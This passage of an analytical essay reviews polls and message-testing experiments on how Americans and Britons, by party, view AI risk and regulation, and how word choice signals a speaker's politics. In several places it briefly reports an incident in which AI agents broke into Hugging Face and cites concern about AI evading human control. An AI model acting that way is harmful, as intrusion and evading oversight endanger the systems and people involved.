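| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 53% | 60% | 7 |
| The risk that AI destroys humanity is moderate or higher | Politico, in The Blaze, September 2026 | 61% | 72% | 11 |
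| Government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 54% | 66% | 12 |
| Development should pause to reduce the risks | Politico, in The Blaze, September 2026 | 44% | 58% | 14 |
| It is important for the US to be the leader in AI | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 54% | 34% | 20 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 58% | 80% | 22 |
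| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | about 50% | about 75% | about 25 |

**Concern** divides the parties least, partly because pollsters often count even mild worry. The Wisconsin figure combines everyone who called AI somewhat, mostly or very risky. Five people in six gave one of those answers, which leaves little room for a gap between the parties. In the Politico results, the size of the gap depends on which answers a reader adds up. In each party, 17% of voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and The Blaze, a conservative outlet, emphasized that agreement. But 26% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters chose the next answer down, a "significant" risk. Adding the "moderate" answers as well produces the 11-point gap in the table.

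Republicans and Democrats agree on some goals for AI policy and differ on others. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most people in both parties agreed on these two goals. Republicans were more likely to rate economic growth and competing with countries like China as highly important, while Democrats were more likely to rate limiting environmental harm that way. A speaker who calls for human control of AI is therefore asking for something most people in both parties want. If she adds that America must beat China, or that data centers are damaging the climate, she is appealing to a goal that one party values more.

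Annenberg found a similar division over the environment. In its summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to affect the environment badly. The gap on privacy and on children's safety online was only 9 points. (In the spring survey there was no gap at all on medical research, where 57% of each party expected a good effect.)

Questions about policy produce wider gaps between the parties, though the gap in Annenberg's survey is less stark than it looks. Only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much. The parties differed over whether it had done too little or "about the right amount"; 12% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans chose the latter. Few people in either party therefore share Sacks's complaint that AI faces too much regulation, although Republicans who are content with present rules might well oppose new ones.

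People answering the question are also grading a government that Trump runs, so a loyal Republican has a reason to answer "about right" that is unrelated to AI. Pew found something similar in March 2025, when Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. When Eichen and colleagues asked whether the government should regulate AI strictly, they found a gap about half as wide as Annenberg's. Loyalty to the president may account for some of the difference, but this is a guess because the two polls were more than a year apart.

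Eichen and colleagues conclude that party identity has no significant effect on opinion about regulation once they control for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. Controlling for ideology weakens this finding because it removes much of what separates the parties, since most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans. The result means that a liberal Democrat and one of the few equally liberal Republicans have similar views on regulating AI.

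The parties also divide over trade-offs with China, and overall results vary widely between polls. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a survey of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach that manages risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The result may be so lopsided because the word "careful" is hard to oppose. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority chose stricter rules even at the possible cost of the American lead. But Politico found that people were split over whether to accept falling behind, as quoted in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). In all three polls, Republicans or Trump's voters gave more weight to speed or the American lead, or less to regulation.

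Opinion can also shift in the same direction in both parties, as it has on data centers. Between Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026 and its summer survey, opposition to building data centers nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Nearly all respondents took part in both surveys. The gap between the parties stayed wide, but by summer Republicans were about as likely to object as Democrats had been in the first survey.

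### Politicians and companies

Mentioning politicians widens the gap considerably. In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled various issues better than he had. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, the parties were 65 points apart on AI, the smallest gap for any policy tested, compared with 75 points on immigration and 76 on inflation. About a quarter of respondents thought Harris and Trump would have done much the same on AI, while 7% thought so about immigration.

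ScienceBlog is also wrong to say that the party gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing". In the same survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little, a gap of 24 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had correctly announced that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view. Reports of "bipartisan agreement" on AI often fail to make clear that the parties can be far apart even when a majority of each holds the same view.

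Neither party has persuaded the public that it can handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do better. Fox News (2026) found in April that 51% of voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Penn, said of the Annenberg results that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

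Opinions of AI companies have started to follow party lines, though Anthropic is an exception. The annual Axios Harris poll scores the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in America (Axios, 2026). In 2024 OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the difference was 12 points. Gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, while Anthropic's was 1 point.

This is surprising, because Anthropic is the company most closely associated with AI safety, and it had angered the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the wider public had come to think of "AI safety" as left-wing, Democrats should have rated Anthropic much higher than Republicans did. Many respondents may not have heard of the dispute, or may have been thinking about the company's chatbot. Still, the result suggests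 that Sacks's view of Anthropic had not spread far among ordinary Republicans when Harris polled them.

### What people think AI will do to the economy

Survey results by party don't show why people favor particular policies. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein and four colleagues, tries to explain this by examining who people think will win and lose from AI. In November 2023, the researchers surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians through the polling company YouGov, asking, for instance, whether AI would replace or complement workers and whether it would raise or lower wages. *Public Opinion Quarterly* later published the study under a slightly longer title.

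The researchers then applied latent class analysis, a statistical method that assumes a population contains a few hidden groups, each with a typical pattern of answers, and estimates each person's most likely group. Magistro (2026), one of the researchers, describes the groups in *Mapping the Mindsets*. "Complementers" see AI as a tool that makes workers more capable, "Substituters" expect it to replace them, "Skeptics" doubt its promised effects, and "Uncertains" do not know what to expect.

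The researchers chose the labels themselves, and "Skeptics" is ambiguous. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, which summarizes a follow-up project, describes the Skeptics as people who lack decisive views. But the label could also suggest people who doubt that AI will do much, and they would probably react quite differently to a warning about AI than people with no firm opinion.

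These beliefs predict what people want from government. Complementers favor policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining and insurance against lost wages. Substituters favor restrictions, including taxes on automation, tighter limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI. In American politics, limiting immigration is a position of the right, while the taxes and regulation seem closer to the left, so neither party offers Substituters everything they want. This may help explain why Bannon and Sanders shared a platform.

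Borwein and colleagues nevertheless conclude that beliefs about AI already divide voters along existing party lines, and that politicians could easily exploit the division. Their survey dates from November 2023. Pew found Republicans more concerned about AI than Democrats that year, but the order has since reversed, so beliefs that went with one party then may now go with the other, or with neither. The survey also can't establish whether the beliefs or the party loyalties came first, since people may adopt a theory of AI's economic effects because it suits their politics. Magistro plans a follow-up project of four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months, which should show whether the link between beliefs and policy preferences lasts.

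### How much voters care

People can hold an opinion about AI without giving it weight when they vote. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

The two groups hardly overlapped. Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. About 7% of those who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Expecting extinction evidently did little to make AI a voting issue, and most of those who named it had some other reason, perhaps jobs or data centers.

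But the headline's "don't care" goes too far. The poll allowed two choices, and a voter struggling to pay rent may put the cost of living first and still be frightened of AI. Others may think no politician can do anything about AI.

That poll predates the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, which raised AI's importance to voters. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, as finding that AI's salience rose as much in one week in September as in the whole previous year. Even after that rise, AI ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. That ranking doesn't support Axios's earlier description of AI as "up there" with jobs, the economy, immigration and climate change as an election issue.

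A rise that follows a week of dramatic news may also fade, and Shor's figure comes from just after the most widely read warning about AI so far. Exit polls will give a better idea of how much AI affected the November elections.

### What these polls cannot show about wording

The differences between these polls don't show which phrasing works better for a campaign. In The Argument's poll, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, while in Shor's poll 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". Agreeing that AI could pose a threat commits a person to much less than agreeing that it will probably kill everyone. Shor's poll also came after a summer of alarming news. Nobody can tell from these two numbers how much of the difference is due to the choice of "threat" over "extinction", the weaker claim or the news.

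Even polls taken at nearly the same time are hard to compare. In June 2026, Pew found a 7-point party gap in the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs. Annenberg's survey, which began the same month, found a 16-point gap in the share expecting a bad effect on employment. Annenberg offered the answer that good and bad effects would be equal, which 28% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats chose. Pew asked about the next 20 years and Annenberg about the next 10. Sampling error could also account for much of the difference between the two gaps.

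Most of these polls are cross-sectional, meaning that each questions its sample once. Repeating a question in the same words, as Pew does, shows that opinion has changed but not why. Pew compares whoever counts as a Democrat or a Republican each year, so some of the change within a party could come from people who switched parties but kept their views on AI. To measure the effect of wording, a researcher has to give different wordings to randomly chosen halves of the same sample, so that nothing else differs between them.

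These polls also record people's own views on AI. A Republican who wants stricter rules may still assume that a stranger who asks for "AI safety" is a Democrat.

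## What experiments show about changing the wording

A campaigner can test whether "AI could kill everyone" persuades more people than "AI could take your job" by randomly assigning half of a sample to read the first sentence and half to read the second. The two groups will then be alike, on average, in party, age and income, and in unmeasured traits such as how much they had already read about AI. If their answers differ, either the wording or chance is responsible.

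Wording often changes opinions about AI by only a few percentage points, so a small experiment can easily miss a real effect or find one that doesn't exist. If about half of people would say yes whatever they read, two groups of 500 will often differ by 3 points by chance, and sometimes by 6. With 3,000 people in each group, chance rarely produces a gap of more than 2.5 points.

Experiments on AI messaging mostly compare whole speeches or headlines that emphasize different things. They measure the combined effect of all the differences, so even a large experiment usually can't show which part of a message mattered.

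### A politician's speech about AI and jobs

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They wanted to understand why parties had given AI so little attention when so many voters worried about it. They preregistered the experiment, filing their plan in advance, which makes it harder to hunt for a convenient result afterwards. The discussion paper has not been peer reviewed.

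Three of the four groups read a short speech by an invented politician, and the control group read nothing. In each speech, the politician made a prediction and a promise, and ended by hoping for an economy "as humane as it is advanced".

- The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work. He promised to promote AI and automation and not let "misplaced fears" stop them.
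- The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons". He promised to protect workers.
- The balanced politician called the effects uncertain, listed both sets of predictions, and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers.

None of the speeches mentioned a political party, weapons, loss of control or extinction. The experiment therefore concerns AI's economic effects and applies to catastrophic risk only by analogy.

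After a quiz on the speech, participants said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and which of three Change.org petitions, if any, they would be willing to sign. The petitions repeated the arguments of the three speeches. The table shows the change from the control group in percentage points. Changes in parentheses are too small to distinguish from chance.

| Outcome | Control group | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
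|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Willing to sign any petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | (+0.8) |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | 12% | (−1.3) | −3.4 | (−0.9) |
| Would sign the balanced petition | 16% | (+0.6) | (+1.3) | (+0.8) |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | 17% | −2.3 | (−1.4) | (+0.9) |

The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention most. The fall after the optimistic speech is less certain than it looks. Battiston and colleagues write that all their results on demand for intervention also hold in simpler tests without statistical adjustment, but their appendix gives this one a p-value of 0.095. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the speech had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

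The speeches changed people's reasons more than their conclusions. When participants wrote down arguments for or against intervention, readers of the pessimistic speech were 12.1 percentage points more likely than the control group to mention job losses, and readers of the optimistic speech were 8.3 points more likely to argue for leaving AI to the market. This is the expected effect of emphasis framing.

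Preferences for particular policies followed the speeches less closely. Readers of the pessimistic speech were more likely than readers of the optimistic one to want a tax on robots. But all three speeches slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, redistribution and education.

### Did politicizing AI reduce mobilization?

The paper's subtitle is "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential". Its introduction makes a narrower claim, which the results support better: the speeches that were not pessimistic reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points. The pessimistic speech did not reduce it. Among people over 65 it even raised willingness by 6.7 points, and among people outside work, education and training by 5.1. (The researchers examined many subgroups, so one or two such results could be luck.)

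"Politicizing" is also a strong word for what the researchers did. Dür and colleagues, writing about trade policy, define a politicized issue as one that is both salient and contested. Nothing was contested in this experiment, because participants read only one speech, with no party attached and no reply from an opponent. About 84% of participants said they did not find the survey politically oriented.

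The drop was in what people said they would do. Only about 3% of the sample went on to sign a petition on the website, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the speeches. Another weakness of the comparison with the control group is that only the other groups had to read a speech and pass a quiz, and the extra work might have made them less inclined to sign a petition. Comparing the speeches with one another avoids this problem. Readers of the pessimistic speech were about 4 points more willing to sign than readers of either of the others.

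In the United States, the optimistic and balanced speeches each cut willingness by 5.1 points. In Germany and Italy, the falls were between 1.4 and 3.0 points, small enough that they could be due to chance. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries, so these results don't prove that Americans respond differently.

The balanced speech increased support for government intervention and made people less willing to sign anything, but different people could account for the two changes. Out of 100 people in the control group, 64 wanted intervention and 45 would sign. After the balanced speech, about 68 wanted intervention and between 41 and 42 would sign. The additional supporters of intervention may not have been willing to sign in the first place, and those who decided not to sign may still want politicians to act.

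The fall in willingness came mainly from people who had no clear view of AI's effect on jobs beforehand. After hearing good arguments on both sides, such a person could reasonably conclude that politicians should deal with AI but be less sure what to ask them for. The optimistic speech probably worked differently, by calming some people who would otherwise have signed the pessimistic petition, but it did not win them over to the optimistic one. In a later survey, even people who had been willing to sign the optimistic petition expected the others to attract more support, and Battiston and colleagues think this put people off signing it.

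The researchers also conclude that the speeches reduced polarization, by which they mean something other than a gap between parties. Their index is

polarization = 4 × (share of optimists) × (share of pessimists).

The index equals 1 when each side has half the people and 0 when either side has nobody. Before the speeches, about 16% of those with a view on AI and jobs were optimists and 52% were pessimists, which gives 0.33. Of the people who signed a petition on the website, 12% chose the optimistic one and 36% the pessimistic one, which gives about 0.17. The index fell because 52% chose the balanced petition. Voters in a two-party election may not have a balanced option. The index also would not detect a split in which all the optimists belonged to one party.

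When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups' policy preferences no longer differed. An American election and the collapse of the German government in the meantime may have overwhelmed any remaining effects. A single short speech is also a weak influence compared with months of campaigning.

### Extinction compared with nearer harms

AI ethics researchers have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalization program of Zurich's universities. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk,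 described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them much more. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that each person has a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that concern about extinction could still draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from other harms. For example, a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose what they inspect, even if voters can worry about both problems at once.

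Even if talk of extinction does not crowd out other concerns, it may still be a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI's risks, and the others work at the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The researchers say that warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act.

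The study used maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. A message scores zero if people pick it as most compelling about as often as least compelling. Having to choose keeps participants from giving every message a high mark, as people tend to do with ordinary ratings.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did modestly well, while people more often rejected those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

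A ranking shows which message people prefer, but a message that comes last can still persuade. If messages about jobs, children and extinction raised support for a law by 6, 5 and 4 points, the extinction message would rank last even though it worked. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that read nothing, so they could not tell whether any of the 18 messages changed anyone's mind. A high rank also does not guarantee action. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, often thinking it was up to them to retrain.

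Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. The mental health score was low largely because of one message, in which a user says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero. A badly written message about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. Their fieldwork took place months before the public learned that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which made loss of control easier to imagine.

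### Message tests by pollsters and campaigners

Organizations that want to influence policy often test messages before using them. Their tests are useful because they involve realistic arguments and real proposals, but few have a control group, and the people running them often have a preferred answer.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes an online survey that the institute designed and ran itself, polling 1,007 likely American voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. In most of the policy questions, voters had to choose between two approaches to AI, each with arguments attached.

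Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. But when they had to choose between the ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. A campaigner could therefore truthfully report that either a fifth or nearly two-thirds of voters chose a ban. Similarly, a ban on local data centers won 57% support when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but the same wording won only 38% when the alternative was data centers with safety requirements and other guardrails.

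The standards option also included appealing guardrails against bioweapons and against AI evading human control, while the no-regulation option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The 78% therefore chose a fairly attractive package over an unattractive one, and a skeptic would probably have described both differently.

Across eight questions about federal oversight, a majority supported it every time, with support ranging from 59% to 78%. The institute concludes that support persists however one asks, but its level varied widely. Wording can't explain all of that 19-point range, because the questions also proposed different policies. In some, respondents chose between oversight and voluntary review or company-led standards. In others, they were asked only whether they supported a single proposal.

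In a dial test, people continuously turn a dial or move a slider to show how they are reacting to a message as they listen. Engagious ran dial tests in two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its summary, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), doesn't name a sponsor or give scores or the number of participants.

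The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to take catastrophic risk seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

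This finding is plausible, but the design can't isolate it because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The two rounds also took place weeks apart, while the incident was still coming to light. To separate these influences, Engagious would have had to randomly assign people, in the same week, to scripts that differed only in whether they cited the executives or the attack.

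The groups also reacted to how the script described policy. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures, such as an emergency "kill switch" or federal testing of AI systems, than to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. In the first round, participants supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a speaker might win support for safety rules without first persuading people that AI could cause a catastrophe.

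*UK Compass* combines focus groups, dial tests and a survey of British adults in December 2025, with an effective sample of 2,774. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights ran the survey, and YouGov collected the data. The report advises people who want stronger AI regulation to present it as a way to rein in the power of technology billionaires.

It bases this recommendation on a question in which people chose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. Overall, 63.5% chose the first and 27.1% the second. The first option led by 90% to 6% among supporters of the left-wing Greens and by 55% to 34% among supporters of the right-wing populist Reform UK. Conservatives were almost evenly split, with 47% choosing the first and 49% the second.

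This result is interesting because majorities of Green and Reform voters rarely agree, but neither option, as quoted, mentions AI. It shows that many British voters distrust billionaires, but not whether mentioning billionaires would increase support for an AI law. To test that, an experiment could ask a random half of the sample about a law to regulate AI companies, and the other half about the same law described as a check on billionaires who own AI companies. The claim that only this frame bridges the Green–Reform divide is also generous, since the two parties' supporters were still 35 points apart.

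The report offers some indirect support for its advice. One of its five recorded messages called for making AI companies pay for creative work and named American firms led by billionaires. After listening, people rated it the highest of the five, at 75.4 out of 100. But it was also the only message about copyright and the only one to call something "robbery", so it's unclear how much the mention of billionaires contributed to the rating.

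In another set of comparisons, each person answered the same question twice, before and after seeing information about how favorably the public viewed AI companies. The report calls this "A/B testing", though the term normally means giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. Most groups of respondents became more supportive of regulation, possibly because of the information, because the survey had made them think about AI for longer, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

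### What a dial test cannot show

The report on the British dial tests gives scores, so they show the method's limits more clearly than the American tests do. A campaigner who looked only at the dial would have dropped the wrong message. The message that called for keeping AI under human control and preventing long-term "runaway risks" finished at 66.1 on the dial, the lowest of the five. A message about innovation and growth had the best opening, and most groups liked it throughout. But when people gave a considered rating afterwards, the long-term message recovered and the innovation message came last, with 67.1.

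A dip on the dial is also ambiguous. In a message about workers, scores fell as the narrator described global corporations replacing British workers with AI, dropping just below the neutral point of 50 in two groups of listeners. The report interprets this as disapproval of the corporations, which the message was meant to arouse. That may well be right, but listeners who found the passage exaggerated would have produced the same dip. The researchers had to look for other evidence, and in later focus groups several people objected to the patriotic opening, which had scored well on the dial.

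Without a comparison group that does not hear the message, a dial test cannot show that the message changes anyone's views. A supporter of regulation may turn the dial up because she already agrees with the speaker. The test also provides little evidence of whether people will remember the message next week, act on it, or keep listening at home, where they can change the channel. A high score also does not show which political side listeners thought the speaker was on.

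### Patterns, sizes and parties

Across these studies, people respond better to dangers and remedies they can picture. Jobs and children placed above extinction in the American ranking, and the long-term message did poorly in the British dial test. In *UK Compass*, British listeners' scores for a message about regulation rose fastest when it proposed an independent watchdog that could inspect AI systems and shut down dangerous ones, gaining 11 to 18 points in every group between the 30th and 42nd seconds. American conservatives likewise preferred specific safeguards to regulation in general.

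Speakers may not need to avoid catastrophic risk. Messages about it did badly in studies conducted in 2025, but Engagious found that a real incident made the risk believable in 2026. The earlier messages may have done badly because the danger was hard to picture, rather than because it was catastrophic. Even in the British survey, among the most populist groups, an argument about AI takeover did slightly better than one about wealth. A new randomized experiment could test this explanation by comparing an abstract warning about loss of control with an account of the Hugging Face attack.

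Randomized changes in message had modest effects. Battiston and colleagues' speeches changed demand for intervention by roughly 3 to 7 points, and willingness to sign by about 3 points or not at all. The effects were roughly twice as large among more attentive participants, but that comparison probably excluded careless people from the groups that took the quiz and not from the control group. The much larger differences in the AI Policy Institute's survey came from changing the alternatives offered. Dial scores can't be compared with either set of results, because an 11-point rise on a dial does not mean that 11% more people agree.

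There is little evidence on whether wording affects the parties differently. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in the speeches' effects between people on the left, in the center and on the right. The AI Policy Institute reports that Republicans and Democrats support most measures at similar rates, but that their support differs when security is involved. Mandatory safety testing before release had 72% support in both parties, while national-security testing of the most capable models had 65% support among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

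This fits the idea that security language is associated with the right, but it doesn't show that such language wins over Republicans. Republicans supported national-security testing less than safety testing, by 7 points, and Democrats did so by 16. The two questions described different proposals, so the words "safety" and "security" may not explain these differences. The 9-point gap between the parties could also be due to chance, since the sample included only about 339 Republicans.

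The institute somewhat overstates Republican agreement. It says every oversight measure it tested won more than 65% support among Republicans, but its own figures show 61% for government-led safety standards and 49% for coordination with allies on standards. Republicans and Democrats both preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, Democrats by a wider margin.

None of these studies randomly attached the name of a real party or politician to an AI proposal, so they don't show how strong party cues are on AI. In the British survey, "AI technology companies" had a net favorability of −24, and adding "US" in front lowered it to −33, which is a small hint of what a label can do. The name of a disliked party might well hurt an AI safety proposal more than that, however the rest of it was worded.

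## How speakers predict what an audience will hear

Someone who speaks publicly about AI safety has to predict what listeners will think she is claiming, for instance whether the danger is a biased hiring program or a machine that nobody can switch off. She also has to predict what they will conclude about her, including which party she probably supports. Message tests mostly measure support for a policy, not what people conclude about the speaker.

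Listeners make both judgments partly by considering what else she might have said. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes linguistic research in which listeners compare a speaker's words with the available alternatives and ask what knowledge or motive would explain the choice. Using a thing's name reveals almost nothing about the speaker if it has only one common name, but the choice can be revealing if there are several. An obvious effort to avoid the usual one can be revealing too.

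### Guessing a side from a word

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a listener should infer from a word:

P(left | word) = P(word | left) × P(left) ÷ [P(word | left) × P(left) + P(word | right) × P(right)]

P(left) is the listener's estimate, before hearing the word, of the probability that the speaker leans left, and P(word | left) is the share of left-leaning speakers who use the word. The calculation is easier in odds. To get the new odds that the speaker leans left, the listener multiplies the earlier odds by the left's rate of using the word and divides by the right's.

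Suppose that speakers on AI are equally likely to lean left or right, and that 30% of the left-leaning ones and 10% of the right-leaning ones say "AI safety". (All numbers here are invented.) A speaker who uses the term is then three times as likely to lean left as right, so hearing it raises the probability that the speaker leans left from 50% to 75%. If 20% of each side say "AI security", hearing that term leaves the probability at 50%.

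A left-leaning speaker who wants to avoid being identified as such might therefore switch to "AI security". But if enough of her allies switch that 40% of left-leaning speakers use the term, while the share on the right stays at 20%, the odds that someone using it leans left rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

| Term | Left-leaning speakers who use it | Right-leaning speakers who use it | Probability that a user leans left |
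|---|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| "AI security", at first | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| "AI security", after the left adopts it | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| "AI safety", if the same speakers gave it up | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The last row assumes that everyone who took up "AI security" had previously said "AI safety". In theory, "AI safety" then becomes the neutral term. Real listeners would probably keep associating it with the left for some time, because they would remember who used to say it.

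A replacement word stays neutral only while both sides use it at similar rates, and no speaker can control how often others use it. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, but it cannot decide who else talks about "AI security".

Listeners' existing beliefs about the speaker also matter. If she is an army officer and they start with a 20% probability that she leans left, hearing her say "AI safety" raises it to 43%, so they would still guess that she is on the right. This is one reason few people mistake Steve Bannon for a Democrat when he calls for a national AI regulator.

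### How much real words reveal

*Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) measures the partisanship of speech in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016. It defines partisanship as how easily an observer who knew how each party tends to talk could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. After hearing a one-minute speech, the observer would have been right 54% of the time in 1873–75, barely better than chance, and 57% in 1989–90, but 73% in 2007–09.

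Those figures suggest that the invented example exaggerates. Its listener reaches 75% after two words, while an observer of a sharply divided Congress reached 73% after a full minute of speech. Scientists and engineers probably follow party vocabulary less closely than members of Congress do. Most single phrases must reveal much less than "AI safety" does in the example, although a few, such as "death tax" for the tax on inherited estates, presumably reveal a lot.

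Gentzkow and colleagues found that the parties' choice of words for the same subject contributed more to the rise than their choice of subjects. Within hours of a gunman killing 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, Democrats were calling the attack a "mass shooting" and Republicans were calling it "radical Islamic terrorism". The first phrase pointed to gun laws and the second to immigration and national security.

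It is not certain why partisanship rose, but it turned sharply upward with the Republican campaign of 1994, when consultants such as Frank Luntz were testing language and distributing what worked to candidates. If that was the cause, successful message testing also makes a party's speakers easier to identify, because the party tells all its candidates to use the words that persuade, and listeners come to associate those words with the party. An AI safety group that circulates a tested vocabulary to its allies risks making them identifiable in the same way.

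When people use a phrase only a few times, one party may account for most of those uses by chance. Gentzkow and colleagues found that methods which ignore this greatly exaggerate partisanship. Ordinary listeners can make the same mistake, because they have no way to correct for chance. If both sides use "AI safety" equally, someone who has heard it from three people has a one-in-eight chance of having heard it only from the left, in which case they may well decide that it is a left-wing term.

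### Where speakers' guesses go wrong

A speaker can apply Bayes' rule properly only if she knows how often her listeners have heard each word from each side, but she usually estimates this from her own experience. In an office where everyone says "AI safety" regardless of their politics, nobody can infer a colleague's party from the term, and staff can easily forget that outsiders have heard it mainly from politicians arguing about it.

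People who study a subject also forget which disagreements outsiders can see. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, gives an example in the forum discussion of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*. Specialists argue among themselves over whether the chance that AI kills everyone is 25% or over 90%. When an outsider asks how things look, a specialist may answer hesitantly, so as not to seem overconfident to colleagues who hold the lower figure. The outsider hears someone who is unsure whether there is a problem, even though either number would horrify most people. (Another participant said he didn't know anyone who made this mistake.)

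Tom Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that campaign staff predict voters' reactions badly because they judge an advertisement by its effect on themselves. Staff tend to be younger, more political and more progressive than the swing voters they want to reach, at least in the Democratic campaign he has in mind. His explanation is sensible but still a guess, since his evidence is a press article about Hillary Clinton's 2016 social media team and a study he remembers but couldn't find.

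Speakers also mistake their online critics for the public. Suppose 100,000 people see a post about AI safety and 300 reply angrily. Those replies come from 0.3% of the audience, the people with the strongest feelings. A speaker who reads all 300 will find it hard to keep the other 99,700 people in mind. David Sacks's attacks on Anthropic, for example, had little visible effect in the Harris poll. Praise misleads in the same way, because admirers are also more likely to write than people who didn't care.

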